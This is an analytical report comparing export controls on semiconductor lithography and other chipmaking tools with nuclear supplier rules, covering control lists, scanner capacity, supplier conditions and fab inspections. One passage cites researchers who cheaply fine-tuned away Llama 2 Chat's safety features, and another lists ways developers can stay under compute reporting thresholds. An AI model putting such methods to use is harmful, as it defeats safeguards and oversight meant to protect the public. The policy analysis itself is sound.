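More tools qualify if the list covers equipment for making any advanced chip. CSIS found 11 types of "advanced node" equipment in the American rules of October 2022, meaning equipment relevant only to making chips above a certain technical level. Its list of "node-agnostic" equipment, which fabs use for both older and newer chips, is much longer. But a trigger list covering all advanced chips would require safeguards on a huge number that have nothing to do with large AI models. Inspectors of enriched uranium don't have this problem, since nearly all of it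 either goes into reactors or could go into weapons.

If the AI chip is instead compared to a centrifuge, a scanner is like the machines that assemble centrifuge rotors. Those machines are on the dual-use list, so a scanner would go there too, no matter how specialised it was.

Heavy water and very pure graphite are on the trigger list but also have uses outside reactors, so the list's rules apply to them only when the exporting government determines that they are for a reactor. Toolmaking states could similarly attach strict conditions to a scanner only when the buyer intends to make AI chips with it. This seems a better model than a list of tools made solely for AI, but governments would have to find out what a fab plans to make and notice if the plan changes.

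### Four tools under the dual-use test

Most chipmaking tools would have to qualify as significant and controllable instead. The table gives a rough judgement on four of them.

| Tool | Uses besides AI chips | Significant for AI chips? | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | Other advanced processors, some memory | Yes | Yes, with one manufacturer and an unmistakable light source |
| Immersion DUV scanner | Chips of many generations | Yes, for the better models | Largely, though China already has many |
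| Etcher | Almost every kind of chip | Only some models | Only if a technical limit separates those models |
| Tool for stacking high-bandwidth memory | Other stacked chips | Yes | Uncertain |

The EUV scanner is an easy case for listing. The immersion scanner is harder because a fab can use it for car electronics as well as fairly advanced processors. Supply is concentrated, however. CSIS put the combined Dutch and Japanese share of the market for lithography scanners and steppers, a related type of machine, at more than 99 percent in 2019. A list could include only the better models, much as the NSG does with lathes.

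Listing every etcher would burden the whole chip industry, but a narrower entry could cover only etchers with a capability that advanced chips alone need. The American list, for example, covers etchers that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, which helps in making the newest kinds of transistor. An ordinary etcher would need a licence only if officials had concerns about the buyer or the use.

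High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips wired together vertically, which lets a processor read data much faster. It goes mainly into AI chips, so a bonding machine built solely for stacking it would come closer to the trigger-list test than an EUV scanner does. But a toolmaker could sell much the same machine for joining other kinds of chip, as inverter makers did with their general-purpose products. China may also be able to replace such tools sooner than EUV scanners. IAPS reports that China has caught up in simpler work such as packaging and testing chips, although stacking this memory is harder than ordinary packaging.

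### Where the national lists draw the line

American law already treats chipmaking tools as dual-use goods. They are on *The Commerce Control List* (eCFR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses several categories of nuclear equipment. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of tool to those listed a year earlier and put them all in two general entries, 3B001 and 3B002.

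Entry 3B001, which the distributor Westcon-Comstor reproduces in its *Annex A*, covers equipment for making semiconductor devices, along with "specially designed" components and accessories. Here the phrase links a part to a machine, whereas the similar-sounding trigger-list test links a machine to a dangerous use. The machines themselves qualify by what they can do. Equipment for growing thin crystal layers, for example, qualifies if it can lay down a material other than silicon with a thickness that varies by less than 2.5 percent either way.

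For lithography, the American entry covers any scanner that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, including every EUV machine. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so whether the entry covers them depends on their resolution and overlay. Resolution is the smallest feature a machine can print, and overlay is the distance by which a new pattern misses its intended position on the pattern below. The October 2023 rule covers machines with a resolution of 45 nanometres or less and an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometres.

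The Dutch rules of June 2023 used the same figure for resolution but set the overlay limit at 1.5 nanometres, so they covered fewer machines. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its licensing to two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, which brought its controls close to the American ones. Japan's control list has included 23 types of chipmaking tool since July 2023, for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection.

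### Why a limit on a tool is not a limit on chips

The resolution test has a flaw that Graphien (2023), in *Litho World & Commerce*, explains. Graphien is the pseudonym of a writer with decades of experience in the chip industry. Engineers relate resolution to the optics with a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and is about 1.35 for an immersion scanner. The factor k₁ depends on how well the fab runs its process. Engineers calculate the k₁ they need from the size of the feature they want to print. Graphien puts the practical minimum at 0.27, which allows an immersion scanner to print features as small as about 38 nanometres.

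Regulators chose a fixed value for k₁ and calculated the resolution from it. The earlier American rule used 0.35, which gave an immersion scanner a calculated resolution of 50 nanometres and left it outside the 45-nanometre limit. The newer rule uses 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres, finer than the machine can print. Every current immersion scanner therefore meets the resolution test. Older machines without the film of water do not, because a lens working in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so their calculated resolution is at least 48 nanometres. In practice, the test only separates immersion machines from older ones. Graphien suggests that regulators could simply have specified the size of the lens.

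The American entry covers only machines that meet both the resolution and overlay tests, so the overlay figure determines which immersion scanners need a licence. This addresses Graphien's other fear, that the resolution figure alone might ban all immersion scanners.

Overlay, the error in aligning one printed layer with another, is a better measure of what a fab can make, but it also depends on how the fab runs its machines. The rules measure the error when one machine prints both layers. Fabs normally send wafers through whichever machine in a matched set is free, which keeps production moving but nearly doubles the error. To make finer chips, a fab can keep each wafer on the same machine for the critical layers, run the scanner more slowly, take more measurements, or strip off a badly placed pattern and print it again before etching makes it permanent. The Dutch limit of 1.5 nanometres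 allowed sales of ASML's 1980Di, apparently on the assumption that Chinese fabs could not use it to mass-produce 7-nanometre chips. Graphien argues that these methods, together with printing a layer in several passes, made such chips possible.

All of this raises costs and reduces output. Graphien estimates that a fab that has to reprint 30 percent of its wafers needs 30 percent more scanners. A limit on tools therefore affects how many advanced chips a country can make, and at what price, more than whether it can make any. This is less of a weakness for AI than it would be for nuclear weapons, because a state needs only a fixed amount of uranium for its first bomb, whereas developers of large AI models need many chips. IAPS expects China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1 to 2 percent of the American companies' total, and attributes much of the gap to controls on tools.

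Overlay limits do even less to hold back chips that can improve without finer patterns. Makers of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, add capacity by stacking more layers, and Graphien notes that they can do this with old immersion scanners. High-bandwidth memory also gains much of its speed from stacking, so a list based on lithography alone would miss an important step in making AI hardware.

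Software makes the limits even less certain. Graphien expected ASML to meet the 2023 rules by selling the same hardware with software that made its overlay worse, and pointed out that ASML could restore full performance later if the rules changed or another chipmaker bought the machine. Toolmaking states could follow the NSG's entry on codes that unlock frequency changers and require a licence for the unlocking software as well as the scanner. They would still need a way to detect buyers who removed the software restriction themselves.

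American officials try to fill these gaps with a form of catch-all control that depends on the chips a fab makes. According to CSIS, under the October 2022 rules SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, could expect a refusal for any American tool for its 14-nanometre plants but could still buy node-agnostic tools for its 28-nanometre plants. The rule worked only if sellers and officials knew which plant would use a machine. IAPS reports that Huawei has since used networks of affiliated companies to get older immersion scanners, and that American inspectors need permission from the Chinese authorities to visit a fab in China.

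## Are lithography machines easier or harder to control than enrichment equipment?

An EUV scanner is easier to keep from a buyer than a uranium centrifuge. Only ASML makes it, it fills dozens of freight containers, and at most about 300 were in use in early 2026. But its use after the sale is harder to control than a centrifuge's, because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium but can't tell from a finished AI chip what its owner will do with it.

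### Makers, machines and parts

The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel estimated in a March 2026 interview that ASML could build about 70 EUV scanners that year and 80 the next, at $300–400 million each. He said that 250 to 300 were already in use, and that even an aggressive expansion would raise output to little more than 100 a year by 2030. These are one analyst's estimates, but the fleet is clearly small enough for ASML to tell a regulator where it delivered every machine.

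Centrifuges are far more numerous than lithography machines. Iran alone had installed about 19,000 by the time it agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015. But on the open market, four companies sell most of the world's enriched uranium: Rosatom of Russia, CNNC of China, Orano of France, and Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners. Orano and Urenco get their centrifuges from a company they jointly own. Nuclear controls have mostly failed outside this market, where governments copied centrifuges or secretly bought the parts for them. Patel thought China might have some EUV machines of its own by 2030, but he saw no other potential rival to ASML.

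There are also more ways to enrich uranium than to print fine patterns. Iraq tried electromagnets, and South Africa used high-speed jets of gas. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, recalls that few people noticed when General Electric acquired the rights to a laser method in 2006, because it looked like another in a long list of processes that had never been commercially viable. Nuclear suppliers have to watch all of these methods. A fab without EUV has one practical fallback, which is to make repeated passes on an immersion DUV machine.

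An EUV scanner is harder to smuggle than a centrifuge because it is much larger. It weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in around 40 freight containers, and the buyer has to reassemble it in a clean room. A centrifuge would fit in a van, and a smuggler can send it in pieces. In 2003 Western governments diverted a ship on its way to Libya and found containers of centrifuge parts on board.

An enrichment plant is also easier to hide than a fab. Iran built its Fordow plant, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, inside a mountain and declared it only in 2009, when Western intelligence agencies already knew of it. A centrifuge plant of that size uses little electricity and gives off little heat. By contrast, Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. According to the studies Ansari reviews, governments could already monitor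 construction of new fabs and use satellite images and electricity data to check whether an existing one had shut down. But they could not tell from outside which chips a working fab was making.

An EUV scanner also depends on parts that have only one source. Patel divides the machine into four main assemblies. Cymer, in San Diego, makes the light source, which produces EUV light by hitting each droplet of tin three times with a laser. A plant in Connecticut makes the stage that holds the mask, a kind of stencil for the circuit pattern. The stage that holds the wafer and the optics both come from Europe, and ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for the optics. The American and German governments could therefore also interrupt production of a machine that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells.

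Few centrifuge parts are this scarce. Many are industrial goods with several makers, such as carbon fibre, corrosion-resistant valves and the inverters that Pakistan bought.

### Do nuclear goods have more manufacturers?

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing may be easier to control than nuclear technology because its supply chain is more concentrated. They write that each of the dual-use goods the NSG covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one. Belfield, a co-author, later repeated the range and wrote that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies. He concluded that this chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material.

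The chip figures are well supported for a few important steps. Besides ASML's monopoly, Sastry and colleagues report that Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

The nuclear range is harder to verify. Sastry and colleagues attribute it to Doyle's *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation* (2019), a 480-page collection, but give no chapter or page. Belfield gives no source. The range is most likely in a chapter on clandestine procurement networks by Ian Stewart, who had worked on the subject at King's College London. A King's College London web page, *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016), introduced a table of approximate numbers of producers. The table covered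 only some of the goods, and only producers in countries outside the NSG.

If the range of 6 to 59 came from that table, both papers misdescribe it. The range would exclude producers in the United States, Germany, Japan and every other NSG member, so the worldwide numbers would be higher. It would also not apply to "each" item on the list. The link to the table is only a guess, but until someone finds the original count, nobody should treat the range as a worldwide total.

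Another estimate suggests that the range is too low. Hund and Weise (2016), in *Engaging Industry in Supporting Self Regulation*, mention research at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, which found that the United States alone probably has thousands of manufacturers of sensitive dual-use technologies. The NSG's first dual-use list had about 65 items. At 6 to 59 makers per item, that would give roughly 400 to 3,800 makers worldwide, even counting a firm once for each item it produced. The comparison is imperfect because the American estimate also includes goods that governments control for their use in missiles or in chemical and biological weapons.

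The bigger problem is that the comparison sets single inputs to an enrichment plant, such as a valve or a lathe, against whole stages of production (EUV lithography and the manufacture of advanced chips). Belfield's wording also implies that dual-use goods are fissile material, which they are not. The EUV scanner is better compared with the complete centrifuge, which also has very few commercial makers. The NSG's dual-use goods are more like etchers, vacuum pumps and the other equipment that a fab buys from competing firms.

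When the two supply chains are matched this way, the chip side is still more concentrated, but the gap is much smaller than the one between "one to three" and "6 to 59". The one clear difference is how many governments a refused buyer can turn to. Some of the thirteen states that could enrich uranium by 2007 were willing to help others, whereas only the Dutch government can license the export of a finished EUV scanner from the factory.

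Having few suppliers and buyers also makes enforcement easier. Hund and Weise found that many makers of nuclear dual-use goods know the export rules but do not see themselves as part of a nuclear supply chain, and that these makers are too numerous for officials to reach easily. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office once used fake companies to buy and export nuclear dual-use items. A fake company could hardly do this with a machine that costs $300 million and is sold to a handful of well-known chipmakers.

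### Where toolmakers compete

Most other chipmaking tools have more than one supplier. Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States compete with Tokyo Electron of Japan in etching tools. All three also sell deposition tools, as does ASM International of the Netherlands. KLA, an American company, leads in inspection but has American and Japanese competitors. Chinese firms also sell some types of etching and deposition equipment. If one government refuses a licence for an etcher, the buyer may be able to get a similar machine from another country, so governments need to coordinate their controls on these tools, as nuclear suppliers did for dual-use goods.

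Immersion DUV lithography falls in between. ASML dominates the market and sells more than a hundred immersion scanners a year, but Nikon of Japan also makes them. The scanners are nearly as hard to move as EUV machines, but a regulator would have to track many more of them, including second-hand ones.

The market for a tool can also be more concentrated than it looks, because only some etching machines can be used to make the newest transistors. Officials should therefore count the firms whose machines can do a particular job in an advanced fab, not all those that sell a type of machine.

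### How many AI chips come from one scanner?

A rough calculation shows how much depends on a single EUV machine. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and an AI chip may combine several dies in one package. An exposure here means one pass of a whole wafer through the scanner.

AI chips per scanner per year = (exposures per year ÷ exposures per wafer) × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per AI chip

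| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per year | 591,000 | Patel: 75 wafers an hour, with the machine running 90 percent of the time |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 20 | Patel, for a 3-nanometre process |
| Good dies per wafer | 36 | About 60 of the largest dies fit on a wafer, and the calculation assumes that 60 percent work |
| Dies per AI chip | 2 | Nvidia's Rubin processor, which has two large dies |

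The scanner can complete the EUV layers of about 29,600 wafers a year, which yield about 1.06 million good dies. At two dies per chip, that is enough for roughly 530,000 AI chips.

The least certain input is the share of dies that work. Chipmakers rarely publish it, and they can sell a die with a few faulty sections switched off. The result falls to about 355,000 chips if 40 percent of the dies are usable and rises to about 710,000 if 80 percent are. The number of exposures matters less. Live in the Future, a technology website, gives about 19 EUV layers for one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes and about 25 for another. With the other inputs unchanged, the result is 560,000 chips at 19 layers and 425,000 at 25.

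These results are too high for a complete AI system because they count only the processor's own dies. Patel estimates that the chips for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity need 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 wafers of memory. The 3-nanometre wafers account for 1.1 million of about 2 million EUV exposures. Most of the rest must go to memory, which needs only about five exposures a wafer on these figures. If one scanner had to print the memory and other chips as well, the central estimate would drop to about 290,000 chips.

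Even that estimate seems high. Patel's figures imply that about 3.5 scanners working for a year can supply one gigawatt. If each AI chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 2 to 3 kilowatts, one scanner would support only about 95,000 to 140,000 chips a year. The figures probably differ because the 3-nanometre wafers also contain general-purpose processors and networking chips, and because fewer dies may work than the calculation assumes.

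A reasonable estimate is that one EUV scanner supports about 100,000 complete AI chips a year, and several times as many if the fab's customer can buy memory and other parts elsewhere. Someone who stole a scanner could not make these chips with it alone. Patel says a 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 lithography layers, so around 50 of them go through older machines, and the fab also needs all its etching, deposition and inspection tools.

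Scanners also provide economic leverage. Patel estimates that the 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion. A buyer who is refused a machine cannot easily get one by paying more, because ASML's own suppliers need years to expand.

For uranium, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a comparison. It limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type and capped its stock of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. At that rate, a hundred hidden centrifuges would take around fifty years. (Newer centrifuges are several times as productive, and a stock of partly enriched uranium shortens the time a good deal.)

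Enrichment inspectors can tolerate small errors in counting centrifuges, but not a hidden plant with thousands of them. A count of EUV scanners would have to be exact, because each scanner is a noticeable share of world capacity. An exact count is realistic, though, because there are only a few hundred scanners and each weighs as much as a large aircraft.

### How much of the output is harmless?

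Both technologies make mostly harmless products. Nearly all commercially enriched uranium becomes reactor fuel. EUV scanners print ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and people use most AI chips for lawful work.

The estimate by Sastry and colleagues that AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips understates how much of a scanner's work now goes to AI. It counts chips regardless of size, and an AI chip's die can cover about eight times the area of a phone processor. It also describes production in 2022. Patel says Nvidia has become TSMC's largest customer, and his interviewer quoted him as forecasting that Nvidia will have around 70 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2027. Some of that capacity will go to networking and general-purpose chips, but most of it will serve AI data centres.

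This makes the EUV scanner a better target for AI controls than it was in 2022. A strict rule on scanners would now largely affect companies that supply AI developers, whereas then it would have mainly affected makers of consumer electronics. Those makers would still bear part of the cost.

A high civilian share of output offers little assurance against misuse in either case. A plant that can fuel one large power reactor could instead make enough material for about twenty weapons a year, so a government would have to divert only a small part of its output to build one. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring its enrichment, but an AI chip that runs a medical model is physically the same as one that helps someone write malicious software. Officials would therefore have to control who gets the chips or monitor how they are used.

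### From the machine to the harm

A government with weapons-grade uranium still has to build the weapon, but few people would believe it wanted the uranium for electricity. Supplier rules can therefore treat unsafeguarded enrichment as a danger in itself.

Many more steps separate a lithography scanner from harm caused by AI than separate enrichment equipment from a nuclear weapon. A fab has to finish the wafers, another plant has to package the dies with memory, and someone has to install the chips in a data centre with enough power. A developer then needs data and skilled staff to train a model. Someone then has to misuse the model, or it has to behave dangerously on its own. Each step gives governments another chance to intervene, but also weakens the case for blaming the toolmaker or the state that licensed the sale.

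The last few steps need far less hardware than training does. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used $200 and one graphics processor to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a model Meta released publicly. The altered model answered most harmful requests. They also warn that some specialised models, for example in biology, might be dangerous without much computation. Controls on scanners can limit who trains the largest models, but they do little to stop someone from downloading and altering one.

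This difference affects the kind of duty a toolmaking state could accept. A nuclear supplier can ask whether a plant will make weapons material, but a toolmaking state would have to ask whether the customers of a fab's customers might use its chips to train a dangerous model, and no fab could honestly promise that they won't.

### No signature and no threshold

Nuclear inspectors can use the traces that uranium leaves behind. They wipe surfaces in a plant with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, which can find microscopic particles and measure their enrichment. In 2003, samples from Iran's Natanz site contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. The IAEA later found that much of it had probably come in on second-hand equipment from Pakistan. The particles were therefore evidence of the machines' past use as well as the plant's current work.

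Computation leaves no such residue, but inspectors can look for indirect signs, such as heavy power use. Ansari describes a method that recognised AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The method was used with cooperating data centres, and nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often this test raises a false alarm.

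Uranium also has agreed thresholds. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent uranium-235, and it treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in such material as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. These thresholds are partly conventions, but a chain reaction requires some minimum amount of material, and that minimum does not shrink each year.

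AI regulators have tried to set thresholds based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. At the performance Sastry and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100 chip, a developer would need about 4,300 chips running for 90 days to reach the European threshold and about 43,000 to reach the American one. One scanner's yearly output would be enough for either, especially since newer chips are faster.

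Neither figure marks a point at which a model becomes dangerous. Better training methods let developers achieve the same results with fewer operations, so a threshold that made sense in 2023 may miss dangerous models later. Ansari also describes how a developer can stay under a threshold by improving an existing model, training a new one on a larger model's outputs, enlarging a model after its first training, or letting it do more computation each time someone uses it.

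Governments could still set a threshold for administrative purposes, as tax authorities do. A toolmaking state could use it to decide which data centres to ask about. But the threshold would not make the state as confident as an inspector who has weighed and sampled a plant's uranium, and governments would have to keep revising it.

### Chips keep working after supply stops

A state that supplies reactor fuel keeps some influence over the buyer, because the operator has to replace part of the fuel every year or two. If the buyer breaks its promises, the supplier can withhold the next delivery. The owner of an AI chip, however, can run it for years after supplies stop, with only electricity and cooling.

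The contrast applies to the products more than to the machines. Centrifuges and scanners both keep working after a supplier cuts off the buyer, though scanners may do so only until they need parts or service that only the manufacturer can provide. According to Patel, the ASML EUV scanners that entered mass production around 2020 may still be in use in 2030. If ASML sold no more of them, the 250 to 300 in use in early 2026 could supply roughly 70 to 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year, provided their owners used them for nothing else.

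A country that cannot replace its old chips loses ground to rivals with newer ones. But as training methods improve, the old chips can produce more capable models than they could when they were new. Denying a country new supplies would therefore hurt it much more if it were trying to match the leading developers than if it wanted a particular dangerous capability.

Engineers have proposed chips that would slow down or stop unless a regulator renewed a digital licence. This would give suppliers something like the influence of a fuel supplier. But Ansari thinks the hardware still needs research and development, and expects many governments to reject an off-switch under foreign control. The licences also wouldn't affect chips already in use.

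### Which is easier to control?

| Criterion | EUV scanners | Centrifuges | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | One company | A few companies, plus national programmes | EUV scanners |
| Number of machines | 250–300 in early 2026 | About 19,000 in Iran alone by 2015 | EUV scanners |
| Moving or hiding them | About 180 tonnes each, in a large and visible fab | Small, and a plant can be underground | EUV scanners |
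| Parts | Some have a single source | Many have several makers | EUV scanners |
| Separating harmless output | The chips look the same whatever their use | Inspectors can measure enrichment | Centrifuges |
| Path to harm | Long, through data centres and models | Short, once the uranium is highly enriched | Centrifuges |
| Threshold for danger | None that lasts | A fairly stable minimum quantity | Centrifuges |
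| Influence after the sale | Chips run for years | Reactor fuel runs out, but centrifuges keep running | Centrifuges, if the buyer also depends on imported fuel |

The importance of each row depends on what the toolmaking states want, so adding up the rows would be misleading. If they want to refuse certain buyers, the first four rows matter most, and EUV scanners are about as controllable as any industrial product can be. The NSG's approach is to supply buyers who accept conditions, which makes the last four rows more important. A toolmaking state that followed this approach could easily find the scanner it had sold, but would struggle to define a breach of the conditions and to prove that one had occurred.

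## What must a buyer accept before it is supplied, and what could serve for chips?

Nuclear suppliers can recognise a breach because the buyer's government makes specific promises before the sale, and IAEA inspectors check the most important ones. States that supply chipmaking tools could require similar promises without much trouble, but no one yet carries out comparable inspections for AI.

### The five main conditions

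The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) sets out the conditions for buying trigger-list items. The IAEA published a newer revision in April 2026, and a presentation the group gave the next month lists the same conditions under the same paragraph numbers.

| Condition | Paragraph | What the buyer's government accepts | Nearest equivalent for a chipmaking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
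| No explosive use | 2 | A formal promise that excludes any nuclear explosive device | A promise that excludes stated uses of AI chips |
| Physical protection | 3 | Security against theft and misuse, at a level it agrees with the supplier | Security for AI chips, tool designs and model weights |
| Full-scope safeguards | 4 | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities | Checks on every advanced fab, or every AI chip, in the country |
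| Retransfer | 9 | The same promises from any later recipient, and sometimes a need for the supplier's consent | The same promises from countries that buy the fab's AI chips |
| Non-proliferation principle | 10 | The supplier's right to refuse even if the buyer meets every other condition | The same right |

The buyer's promise in paragraph 2 of the guidelines excludes nuclear explosives whatever the buyer calls them, which avoids the old dispute with India over what "peaceful" means. A state that supplies chipmaking tools would need an equally plain promise. For example, "no training run above a stated size without notice to a regulator" is at least clear, while "no dangerous AI" is too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

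Physical protection is the buyer's responsibility, but the two governments agree on the level in advance. Nobody is likely to steal a 180-tonne scanner, so a chip version would protect the finished AI chips and the toolmaker's confidential designs, and could also cover the models developers train on the chips. Belfield points to five security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for AI developers. He wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, at which a developer could probably keep out criminal gangs.

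Under the retransfer rule, anyone the buyer passes the goods on to must accept the same conditions. The rule also covers trigger-list items that the buyer makes in an imported plant or with imported technology. The buyer needs the original supplier's consent before passing on enrichment equipment or material usable in weapons. The retransfer rule would matter more for chips than it does for reactor fuel, because a reactor operator generally uses the fuel it buys, while a fab sells nearly everything it makes, much of it abroad. A condition that applied only in the fab's own country would miss most of the people who use the chips.

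Paragraph 4 also covers what happens if IAEA inspections end. If a buyer's agreement with the IAEA ends, the buyer must make a new one that covers at least the supplied items. If the IAEA can no longer inspect, the two governments should work out their own checks, and a buyer that rejects those checks should let the supplier take the goods back. A toolmaking state could put the same take-back clause in a contract for a lithography scanner, but it would need the buyer's cooperation to dismantle the machine and pack it into 40 containers.

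Suppliers should consider suspending sales while the IAEA investigates a serious breach. If the agency's board formally finds that a state has not complied, the suppliers must hold a special meeting within a month, though each government still decides whether to stop its exports.

Under the non-proliferation principle, which members adopted in 1994, a supplier should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the goods will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Members later extended the principle to cover nuclear terrorism. The Nuclear Suppliers Group explains that, in rare but important cases, joining a treaty does not guarantee that a state will comply with it. Iraq had recently shown this. The group adds that suppliers have refused few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. If so, suppliers have reserved the principle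 for exceptional cases. If toolmaking states routinely refused sales on this ground, buyers would soon conclude that meeting the other conditions was pointless.

The group's own members, most of which import nuclear goods, give the same assurances as outsiders. But the five recognised nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept full-scope safeguards. This exemption makes some sense in a system that aims to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb. An equivalent exemption for the countries that lead in AI would cover the United States and China, and so exclude most of the large training runs that chip rules are meant to reach.

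### Why inspecting the imported item is not enough

The Zangger Committee's conditions cover only the supplied item and the nuclear material that passes through it. In 2005 the committee reported that its members were discussing full-scope safeguards as a further condition. Its March 2026 paper, which appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), still lists only the original three conditions. The missing condition has little practical effect today, because all 39 members also belong to the NSG and have agreed to its stricter rule.

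An example shows why the stricter rule is needed. Suppose a country has two identical reactors, each of which uses 100 tonnes of natural uranium a year, and its mines produce 100 tonnes a year. It can run only one reactor, so if it wants electricity, it has no uranium left for making plutonium.

A foreign supplier then sells the country 100 tonnes of uranium a year for Reactor A, and that fuel is under safeguards. Inspectors count the fuel in and out and never find any missing. Meanwhile the country loads its own uranium into Reactor B, which inspectors may not enter, and extracts the plutonium for weapons. It has kept every promise it made about the imported fuel, yet it could not have run Reactor B without the import.

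Full-scope safeguards put Reactor B under inspection as well. The import still frees 100 tonnes of domestic uranium, but the country can no longer turn that uranium into weapons without deceiving the inspectors or openly breaking its agreement.

Analysts argued over a case of this in 2006, when the United States planned to resume nuclear trade with India. India proposed separating its civilian and military facilities and keeping eight heavy-water reactors outside safeguards. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) reported concern that the plan could let India rapidly expand its production of weapons material. Some Indians saw this as an advantage. The news site Rediff quoted an argument for classing as many power reactors as possible as civilian, so that they could run on imported uranium and India could "conserve our native uranium fuel" for weapons.

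Tellis (2006), in *Atoms for War*, replied that India's uranium shortage was temporary because the country was already improving its mines and mills. On this argument, imports could free domestic uranium but would not much enlarge India's arsenal. An Indian official whom Rediff also quoted had said in July 2005 that fuel would last only until the end of 2006, which suggests the shortage was real at the time. So imports help a weapons programme most when they relieve a shortage that the country can't soon relieve by itself.

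A country that cannot buy EUV machines has that kind of shortage in advanced lithography. Suppose an old fab with immersion scanners divides its wafers equally between phone processors and AI chips. A toolmaking state supplies a new fab in the same country, on condition that the new fab makes only phone processors. The country could then move its phone production there and use the old fab only for AI chips, doubling their output, and inspectors at the new fab would find no violation.

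A condition covering every advanced fab in the country would reveal the change. But the country could free the same capacity without a new fab by importing phone processors. Toolmaking states could hardly control that trade, so their version of full-scope safeguards would have to count all the AI chips a country makes, however it freed the capacity to make them.

### Counting what a fab makes

The least intrusive condition is a declaration in which the fab would report how many wafers it processed, which chips it made and who bought them. The toolmaking state would then compare these figures with what the fab's machines can produce.

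A fab could hide a lot of production from this comparison by understating how much its scanners run. On the previous section's assumptions, ten EUV scanners that run 90 percent of the time can complete about 296,000 wafers a year. If the fab reported that they ran only 80 percent of the time, it could hide around 33,000 of those wafers, enough to make the main processors for roughly 590,000 AI chips.

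The machines' electronic logs would narrow the gap. ASML's engineers already visit customers to maintain their scanners, so they could collect exposure counts from the logs. Chipmakers would worry about what competitors could learn from the counts, and they would have to accept this use of them when they bought the machine. The toolmaker would also be partly policing its best customers, so a government would want to check the logs itself occasionally.

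Inspectors could go further and examine the fab's masks. Each chip design needs its own set, so they could compare the masks in use with the declared products and then count a random batch of wafers. This would give them a much better idea of how many AI chips the fab makes.

Companies and governments have resisted such visits before. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. He suggests that data centre inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks. A similar limit in fabs would protect some secrets, but masks are among the things chip designers most want to hide.

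Under paragraph 15 of the nuclear guidelines, suppliers should encourage the designers of nuclear plants to make safeguards easy for inspectors to apply. ASML could likewise make new scanners easier to inspect by fitting them with a sealed exposure counter. Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, so long as tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

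### Following the chips and regulating their users

Fab inspections can establish how many AI chips exist but not where they go. Belfield proposes tracking them with a register in which every top-end AI chip has a unique identity and companies record each change of owner. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give companies a reason to check their customers. He thinks the register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list now looks incomplete, since it omits Chinese chip designers and the specialised cloud companies that rent out AI chips.

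A register would also let auditors work from samples. Belfield expects random checks to catch diversion because a large training run needs so many chips, and a rough calculation supports him:

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ, where n is the number of chips checked

A developer would need about 43,000 frontier AI chips to reach the old American reporting threshold in 90 days. If someone diverted that many, or 0.2 percent of the world's roughly 20.2 million, auditors who asked to see 1,400 chips picked at random from a register would have about a 95 percent chance of asking for at least one of the missing ones. But the register would have to be complete, and hundreds of thousands of chips already have no known owner. Auditors would also need a way to tell a diverted chip from one that its owner had scrapped and forgotten to report.

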